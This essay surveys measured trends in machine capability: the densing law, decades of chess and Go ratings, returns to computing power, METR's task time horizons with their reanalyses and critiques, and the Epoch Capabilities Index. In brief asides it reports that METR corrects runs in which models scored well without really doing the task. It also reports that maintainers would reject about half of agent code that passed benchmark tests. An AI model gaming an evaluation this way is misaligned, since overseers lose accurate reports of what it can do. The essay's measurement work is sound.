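Developers can also try to get more capability out of a model of a given size. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, borrowed Moore's idea of density to measure this for large language models, which learn to predict text. Instead of transistors they count parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts:

capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score / parameters the model has

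To find the numerator, the researchers trained small reference models of six sizes and measured how prediction error fell as size increased. They then used larger models to fit an S-shaped curve relating prediction error to test scores. Together, these two relationships give the size of reference model that would achieve a given score. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, its density is 3.

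Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 openly available models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density reached so far doubled about every 3.3 months. Llama 1, which Meta released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the best models of 2024 reached about 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development* reports that the team later extended the study to 51 models and found a doubling time of 3.5 months up to April 2025. The rate barely changed, which is encouraging, but adding models to an earlier sample is a weaker test than a forecast made in advance.

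Smaller models are cheaper to run. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the price of using a model at least as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7.5 cents per million tokens (short pieces of text), a 267-fold drop. Better software for running models also contributed.

The densing law is less informative about efficiency in training. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better training data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so part of the gain in capability at a given size came from a longer training run. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may also have trained their models on the test questions, which would make the models look denser than they are. The researchers belong to the team that develops MiniCPM, one of the densest models in their sample.

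The doubling does not extend to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared the factual accuracy of 100 open models after allowing for their size. If density had doubled every 3.5 months on these questions too, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was about 1.6 points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper goes too far in calling this a falsification of the densing law, because Xiao and colleagues made their claim about the best models on five particular tests, and the paper accepts that density has increased on reasoning tests. The result does narrow the law's scope, since developers have learned to fit much more reasoning into a small model but apparently no more facts.

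## Machine performance before large language models

The densing law is based on models released over little more than two years, and steady doubling over such a short period is consistent with almost any long-term curve. Records for games, weather forecasting and some kinds of mathematical problem cover several decades. In most of them, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly.

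### Sixty years of computer chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, then estimates which side is winning in each position it reaches. If each player always had ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead, a million. Each extra move multiplies the work by ten, so search depth increases only at a steady rate even when computer speed grows exponentially.

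Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found a gain of 38 points a year from 1957, when a program first played a full game, to 2019. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the research group AI Impacts estimated that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to surpassing the best human players.

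The table adds ratings from *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) and the Computer Chess Index (2026). The ratings come from different lists, so small differences between rows mean little. The highest rating any person has reached is 2,882.

| Date | Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s and 1960s | Early programs | 800–1,200 |
| 1980 | Best programs | About 2,000 |
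| 1984 | Best home chess computer | 1,631 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue, on an IBM supercomputer | About 2,900 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.1, on an ordinary PC | About 2,900 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3,547 |
| January 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3,553–3,665, depending on thinking time |

Grace attributed about half of the gain to faster hardware, although the estimates varied widely. Running one program with different amounts of computing shows the effect of hardware more clearly. Hippke made Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, play against itself and halved its time twelve times. The first halving lowered its rating by 14 Elo points and the last by 335. The full 4,000-fold cut in computing lowered the rating from 3,302 to 1,903.

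Extra computing power helps a given chess program less and less, even when the gain is measured in Elo points. How soon the gains shrink depends on the program, and an older one, Houdini 3, kept gaining for longer. The historical trend stayed fairly straight because programmers also kept writing better programs. On a good home computer of 1997, Stockfish 8 would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to Deep Blue that year. Home computers running the programs of their own time did not reach that level until about 2006.

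Progress in ratings has since slowed. With the longest time to compute its moves, Stockfish gained 56 points a year on the Computer Chess Index between February 2018 and October 2021, and 14 a year from then until January 2026. With the shortest time, its gains fell from 98 points a year to 25.

The software is still becoming more efficient. The Stockfish team reports that version 17, from 2024, analyses games at least six times faster than version 14, from 2021, at about the same quality. That is a doubling roughly every 15 months, while the program's ratings rose by only about 60 to 110 points. Version 19 came out in 2026 and beat version 18 by up to 44 points in the team's own tests.

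### Go and the arrival of AlphaGo

Go is much harder than chess for a program that works by looking ahead. After each player has made one move, a chess board can be in 400 positions and a Go board in about 130,000. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

Go players measure differences in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker side needs at the start for an even game. Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches, the handicap at which a program could beat strong teenage players fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, and at another point it did not change for three years.

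In 2006 Go programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many games from each candidate move and favours the moves that win most often. In 2015 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. The next year it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1. Its successor AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,135, while the top human player is rated about 3,800.

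Thompson and colleagues estimate that Go programs have gained an average of 84 Elo points a year since the 1970s. AlphaGo Zero's lead over the best human equaled about 16 years of progress at that pace, but programs achieved it within about two years of their first win against a professional. The true jump may be smaller, since DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero mainly from games against other programs. Part of the jump also came from using more computing power. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much as Deep Blue. Go programs have stayed far ahead of professionals ever since.

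### Grace's six domains

Grace surveyed six areas to find out how fast algorithms improve and whether they do so smoothly. The areas were games, logic problems, factoring, physics simulations, operations research (planning and scheduling) and machine learning.

| Area | Pace of improvement up to 2013 | Role of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula) | 5–15% a year | Nearly all, since hardware hardly changed |
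| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | About half |
| Go | About one stone a year | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential gains in effective speed | About half |
| Mixed integer programming (a method for planning problems) | Speed doubled each year | All, since the hardware was fixed |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Unclear |

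Grace concluded that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Most gains were incremental and formed fairly smooth curves over several years.

Factoring shows how much extra input a steady gain can require. The largest number that anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but the processor time used for each record rose roughly 10,000-fold after 1990. Progress has since slowed. The record reached 250 digits in 2020, while the old pace would have taken it to about 260.

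For machine learning, by contrast, Grace quoted the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose impression was that language and vision software usually levels off well below human ability. In his example, programs that extract facts from news stories had improved from about 40% accuracy to the mid-60s in 35 years. Language models now do this sort of work easily. The plateau was real, but it depended on the methods of the time, and extrapolating from it would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

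Grace also described two studies of speech recognition in which errors fell linearly as training data grew exponentially. According to one extrapolation, perfect transcription would require between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech.

### What a tenfold increase in computing buys

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relationship in five fields. For each one, they collected past results and the computing power behind them, and fitted a straight line:

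performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

Here b is the gain from each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 22 | Error falls by 0.33 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
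| Offshore oil drilling by BP | 33 | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% |

Weather forecasting has the best record of the five. The US weather agency's error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. Its computing power grew by about half each year and has increased nearly a trillion-fold since 1956. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the sides of each box takes eight times as much computation.

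The last column of the table overstates the effect of computing power alone. Programs improved as computers got faster, so a line fitted only to computing power includes the effects of both. This is probably why computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess, while Grace attributed about half the progress to hardware. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the effect of the algorithms people needed to use the extra power. For cause and effect, they rely on experiments within each field, such as letting a forecast run for twice the usual time to see whether it improves.

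The oil result is the least secure. BP's computing power grew tenfold about every four years, which on this estimate should have raised its success rate by 10 percentage points a year, while the loss of easy drilling sites should have lowered it by 14. Because computing power rose almost in step with time, these two large, opposite effects are very hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues also planned to study three other oil companies, but found too little data on two and did not trust the data on the third. For protein folding, they went through about 200 papers and could work out the computing power for only five models.

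They conclude that linear gains require exponential growth in computing power. But a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by the same small factor, fits about as well in most of the fields. The choice of unit also matters, since adding 242 Elo points to a chess player's rating multiplies the player's odds of winning by four. On either scale, doubling the computing power improved performance by much less than a factor of two. To keep up the historical pace, people had to keep multiplying the computing power or find better algorithms.

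Two of the five fields have changed a lot since then. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 92 out of 100 on protein folding, so one or two more tenfold increases would take the fitted line past the maximum score. In 2025 the European weather centre began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model, trained on records of past weather, is more accurate on many measures and needs far less computation for each forecast.

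### An index built from thousands of benchmarks

Single fields may be special cases, so Douglas and Verstyuk tried to measure machine learning as a whole. They used Papers With Code, a website that listed the best results on 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, such as translating a particular set of sentences from English into German.

The index is calculated daily from new benchmark records. The percentage improvements over the previous records are averaged for each day, with more weight given to benchmarks that more models have attempted. This average is multiplied by the number of records broken that day and divided by the number of benchmarks added over the past year. The result is then compounded over time.

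Suppose researchers break two records on one day, by 10% on a benchmark with 30 entries and by 4% on one with 10 entries. The average improvement, weighted by number of entries, is 8.5%. If the website gained 1,000 benchmarks over the past year, the index rises by 8.5% × 2/1,000, or 0.017%. Because the divisor counts only recent additions, old benchmarks that nobody uses any more don't hold the index down permanently.

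An index of this kind is useful because it can continue after individual benchmarks reach their maximum. But how fast it rises depends partly on whether researchers report accuracy or errors. A model that raises accuracy from 90% to 95% counts as a 5.6% improvement, while the same result reported as a fall in errors from 10% to 5% counts as 50%. The website closed in 2025, so nobody can extend the index from the same source.

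The index doubled every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk treat Elo as the logarithm of strength, and by that measure the strength of chess programs doubled at a similar rate. At a gain of 50 points a year, a program's odds of winning against a fixed opponent double about every 2.4 years.

Papers and patents doubled only every ten years, a fifth as often as computing resources. Douglas and Verstyuk's formula, with its exponent of 0.2 for computing, gives this ratio without being fitted to the AI data, so the match is fairly impressive. However, the formula gives exactly five to one only if the number of researchers stays constant, and it grew. If that number had doubled every 20 years, the formula would give a doubling of research output about every seven years.

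Benchmark performance also improved much faster than the formula predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI took a growing share of all computing. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, equalled 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If the computing used for AI doubled every six months, as training compute did over those years, output would double every two and a half years, close to the benchmark rate. But the number of papers would then have grown much faster than it did, so no single record of computing fits both benchmark performance and the number of papers.

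### How often technology jumps

Smooth growth in the past is a weaker basis for extrapolation if technologies often jump. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 technological trends and measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been growing by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

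Of the 38 trends, 20 (53%) had at least one jump of more than ten years. In 12 (32%), at least one jump exceeded a hundred years and clearly broke with the earlier trend. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these shares are closer to upper limits than to averages. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a broader check of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12, of which about four would meet the stricter standard by a rough estimate.

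Some jumps came from steady progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but could not beat the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When they first crossed non-stop in 1919, they were about four times faster than the best ships.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern*, built in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it was 400 years early. But warship sizes had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

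*Historic trends in chess AI*, by AI Impacts, reports no jump between 1984 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. The largest jump was equal to four years and came in 2008, when a new program took the lead just as the testers switched to faster computers. AI Impacts also found no jump of more than ten years for AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, though it had only two years of earlier results for comparison. Measuring jumps in years of progress makes large ones rare in fast-moving fields, since a ten-year jump in chess would mean gaining about 500 Elo points at once. The 38 trends AI Impacts studied did not include Go, where AlphaGo might well have qualified as a jump of this size.

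### Which fields have long records

People keep records where progress is easy to measure and worth reporting, so these fields may not represent machine capability in general. Grace's data on logic problems show how large this bias can be. On practical and handmade problems reused in successive competitions, the best solving times fell by about 19% a year. On one problem that a researcher picked afterwards to illustrate progress, the time fell from 30 minutes in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Grace therefore advises treating many such estimates as optimistic.

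Long records may also make progress look steadier than it usually is. If researchers solve a problem in one leap, they stop collecting data on it, and if they get stuck, many move on, so the record is short in both cases. Long records come from fields where people kept making moderate gains for decades, so their smooth curves are not surprising.

Benchmarks have a related problem, because researchers replace them once models solve them. Models already score perfectly on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits. The replacements are harder tests that current models can partly solve, so an index of current benchmarks always has room to rise. Chess is an exception, because programs play each other and the opposition improves as they do. If researchers had switched to a harder game once programs mastered chess, the record would not show the slowdown since 2021.

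## The length of tasks that AI models can complete

Researchers keep replacing their benchmarks, so a long record of machine capability needs a scale that carries over from one set of tasks to the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each task by how long it takes a skilled person. This puts looking up a fact and debugging a program all day on the same scale, and METR can add longer tasks as models improve. Its chart is probably the best-known evidence for a law of growing machine capability. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law.

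### From timed tasks to a time horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. A task must be a single piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour problems does not count as a thousand-hour task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally from the same instructions the models get.

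METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, less than the ordinary average of 2.3. People typically made about four attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and METR had to rely on an expert's figure for 29% of tasks.

Each model then attempts every task six times without human help. METR's staff look for runs in which the model got a good score without really doing the task, and correct those scores. Finally, a logistic regression finds the curve that best matches the model's successes and failures:

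p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. In terms of the odds of success, the same equation is a straight line on a logarithmic scale of task length:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

This is item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time in place of a question's difficulty. A note by METR (2026) on its modelling assumptions gives the version that turns any success rate into a task length:

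t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes (137 minutes) at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two numbers determine the whole curve. For p = 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives a β of about 0.81.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
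|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking it to try again would not help someone whose task is among those it always fails.

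The time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long the model can work by itself. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The human times are those of newcomers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

### What METR found in 2025 and 2026

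METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reaching about an hour. By August, growth seemed to be speeding up. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. But no model had made a very large jump, and GPT-5 was well short of the eight hours that had seemed possible for that summer.

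In January 2026 METR revised its set of tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and changing 53. The table shows the doubling times that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports for the old and new sets, with the equivalent yearly growth.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days (3.6-fold a year) | 196 days (3.6-fold) |
| 2023–2025 | 165 days (4.6-fold) | 131 days (6.9-fold) |
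| 2024–2025 | 109 days (10-fold) | 89 days (17-fold) |

The figures in the top row agree partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. For the period from 2023 onward, the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The estimated doubling time therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

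*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revision, described the new pace as tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

By then METR was running out of hard tasks. In February it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test set contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with the existing trend.

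Longer tasks are expensive to add. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

METR published its next update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, so the forecast slowdown had not arrived.

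These results are a fair test of the trend from March 2025. If a horizon of one hour had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The measured figure is nearly four times higher, although it comes from different tasks. Growth continued on new data, as a law would require, but its rate could not have been predicted from the original trend.

The February and November figures are harder to compare. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called such forecasts much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), but 24 hours turned out to be close to November's 27. If Opus 4.6 really had a time horizon of 12 hours in February, growth at November's doubling time of 3.6 months would have taken the best models to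 nearly 70 hours. Perhaps the February estimate was too high, or the new tasks are harder than earlier tasks of the same length. A slowdown during 2026 could also explain the gap, but would be difficult to reconcile with such a short doubling time.

METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's researchers did not consider any of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

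### Reanalyses of the record

METR's method assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time humans take. They repeatedly fitted their curves to four-fifths of the data and predicted the remaining fifth, and their predictions were more accurate than those of METR's method. As explained in the discussion of units, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes.

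GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025. The best models therefore crossed most of the flat stretch in those two years, and a fairly small gain in ability could have produced much of the increase. But the time horizon grew at least as fast after it passed an hour, where longer tasks are harder, so the flat stretch cannot explain the more recent growth. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. The time horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the method itself does not create the trend.

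The human times are another possible source of error, since METR treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how errors in them would affect the results. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

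The doubling time is so stable because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is too high by a factor c, every time horizon is too high by the same factor:

log(c × h) = log c + log h

Multiplying every task time by the same factor c moves the whole line on the logarithmic chart up by log c but doesn't change its slope, which determines the doubling time. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose the best measured time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 8 hours, which is nearly seven doublings, but METR's times for the long tasks were double the true values. The true increase would be nearly six doublings, and the true doubling time would be about 17% longer.

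ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated the growth. Errors in the other direction are also possible, because METR timed people successfully on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its revised set. Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, mentions this problem in a note for METR (2026) and accepts that it could have distorted estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

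### Higher reliability and other kinds of work

A 50% success rate is sensible to measure because the data constrain a curve best near its middle, but few employers would accept it. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR reports that time horizons at 80% success follow a very similar trend to those at 50%. This similarity is weaker support than it seems, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter curve for each model. If the slope β were the same for every model, both horizons would have exactly the same doubling time, however the models performed on easy tasks.

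The shared curve can also be misleading for individual models. Kwa explains that when a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which can lower the model's 80% time horizon even though it has not become worse at anything. The statistical reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* questions the shape of the growth curve and argues that METR's 80% time horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

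The formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about half a minute at a 99% success rate, but METR does not publish 99% time horizons. Kwa estimates that measuring them would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero.

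Kwa reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that those for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models are poor at interpreting images. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, although the time horizons themselves differed. A June 2026 study of models answering without written reasoning found that time horizons doubled more slowly, at rates that differed by field.

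Even within software, a task's length does not always predict how difficult it is for a model. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours involved, and a model's chance of completing it. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

The record is therefore most reliable for 50% time horizons on self-contained software tasks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. The trend before 2023 depends on a few early models and on tasks that take people seconds. In early 2026 METR had too few long tasks to distinguish the best models, and its November results use a new task set that has not yet had the same outside checks.

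### Ramez Naam's comparison with real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs, as METR itself says. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this makes METR's chart badly misleading about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. The argument relies on internal figures from OpenAI and Google for how often AI agents succeed at work employees give them.

Comparing estimates for the same models at 80% success, Naam finds that benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. Using the best models available on 1 September 2026 instead, Naam gets a benchmark-based time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply time horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more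 slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

The Google data come from the published description of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and the OpenAI data come from its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) gives some of the OpenAI results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They managed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. The type of work matters as well as its length.

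The 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, not a METR measurement. One objection discussed in an addendum to the essay is that this index may be the wrong tool. METR's own best figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% figures is the same as for GPT-5, that means about 5 hours at 80%, or 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This rough estimate suggests that the ratio of 33 is more realistic than 133.

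The gap is also smaller at 50% success. If agents complete 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, OpenAI's internal 50% time horizon must be around two hours, and METR's figure is about 13 times as long.

Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. An employee may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to implement an idea that can't work. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of all tasks, but only 59% to succeed at half. On GPT-5's curve, this would make the 80% time horizon 5.5 times shorter and the 50% time horizon only about a third shorter. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. So the 80% level exaggerates the difference between a clean benchmark and messy work, although an employer would still have to deal with the failures.

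The companies' counting methods also raise questions. Fortune (2026), covering an earlier OpenAI report from September, describes tasks that took *agents* four to eight hours. METR counts the hours people would need, which are usually several times longer. If OpenAI's November figures also use the agents' time, Naam's ratios are too high. Another detail points the opposite way, since more than half of the successful tasks in that four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that OpenAI's September success charts left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could bias the success rates in either direction.

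Naam is surely right that models do much worse on ordinary work than METR's time horizons suggest. METR has also found that models' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A study in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. Developers can also train models on automatically scored tasks, so benchmarks of this kind probably overstate the models' abilities.

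For a law of growth, whether models are improving more slowly on real work matters more than how far behind they are. If real tasks were always 33 times harder than METR's, the models would be about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the November rate, but they would improve just as fast. Naam's argument depends on the gap widening, and the evidence for that covers four months at one company.

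METR's trend predicts only slightly more than one doubling in four months. Changes in the tasks employees assign could easily hide an improvement of that size. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes researchers giving agents increasingly complex tasks and the agents succeeding more often. If two-hour tasks were harder in October than in June, the success rate at that length would understate the improvement. A company could check this by saving a sample of the tasks its employees assigned in June and giving them to each new model.

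## Capability indices and pretraining loss: do the measures agree?

METR's time horizons are based on one organisation's tasks, most of them in software. If machine capability grows by a law, measures based on other material should show the same growth, and any change of pace should appear in all of them at about the same time. Two such measures go back to 2022 or earlier. One is an index that combines dozens of benchmarks. The other is pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts text before its developers train it to do anything else. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026.

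### One scale from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, links many benchmarks through the models that took several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

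C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that depends on how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 1, and the easy one has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 88% on the easy one, which puts its capability at 2. A new model has taken only the hard one and scores 73%. Those two scores can't be compared directly, but a third model took both benchmarks and scored 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its capability is therefore 1 and the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2, which puts the new model's capability at 3.

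Ho and colleagues solved this problem for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. The published index sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150. Only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful, as the website Globaia points out beside its chart of the index. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI adds data.

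The best models improved by about 0.55 of the original units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart, or 20 points on the published scale, so this is about 13 points a year. The growth was close to linear. The calculation uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method did not impose this trend.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) suspects that capability indices may tend towards straight lines because people design new benchmarks in reaction to the latest models, and perhaps train models in reaction to the latest benchmarks. The top of the scale is also the least certain. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how hard those benchmarks are.

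A single number also hides differences between companies' models. Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software, and several do worse on GeoBench, which tests interpreting images. Google's models show roughly the reverse. The predictions are still decent overall, accounting on average for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

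The index agrees well with time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that METR had tested and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A steady gain in C therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 7.6 a year. The ECI has since risen by 14 or 15 points a year, which corresponds to nine- or tenfold growth under the same formula. METR measured about tenfold growth in November 2026 with new tasks. The two measures are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on programming. Some single benchmarks also match time horizons more closely than the index does. FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, explains 97% of the variation, though for only about ten models. The median across the 18 benchmarks with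 enough data is 62%.

### The break of 2024

The linear trend has one clear break, in April 2024. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 and found that the frontier, meaning the best model available at each date, rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 a year after it. The scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. The break roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

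Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same bend in other data. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and compared how well they predicted the later part. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

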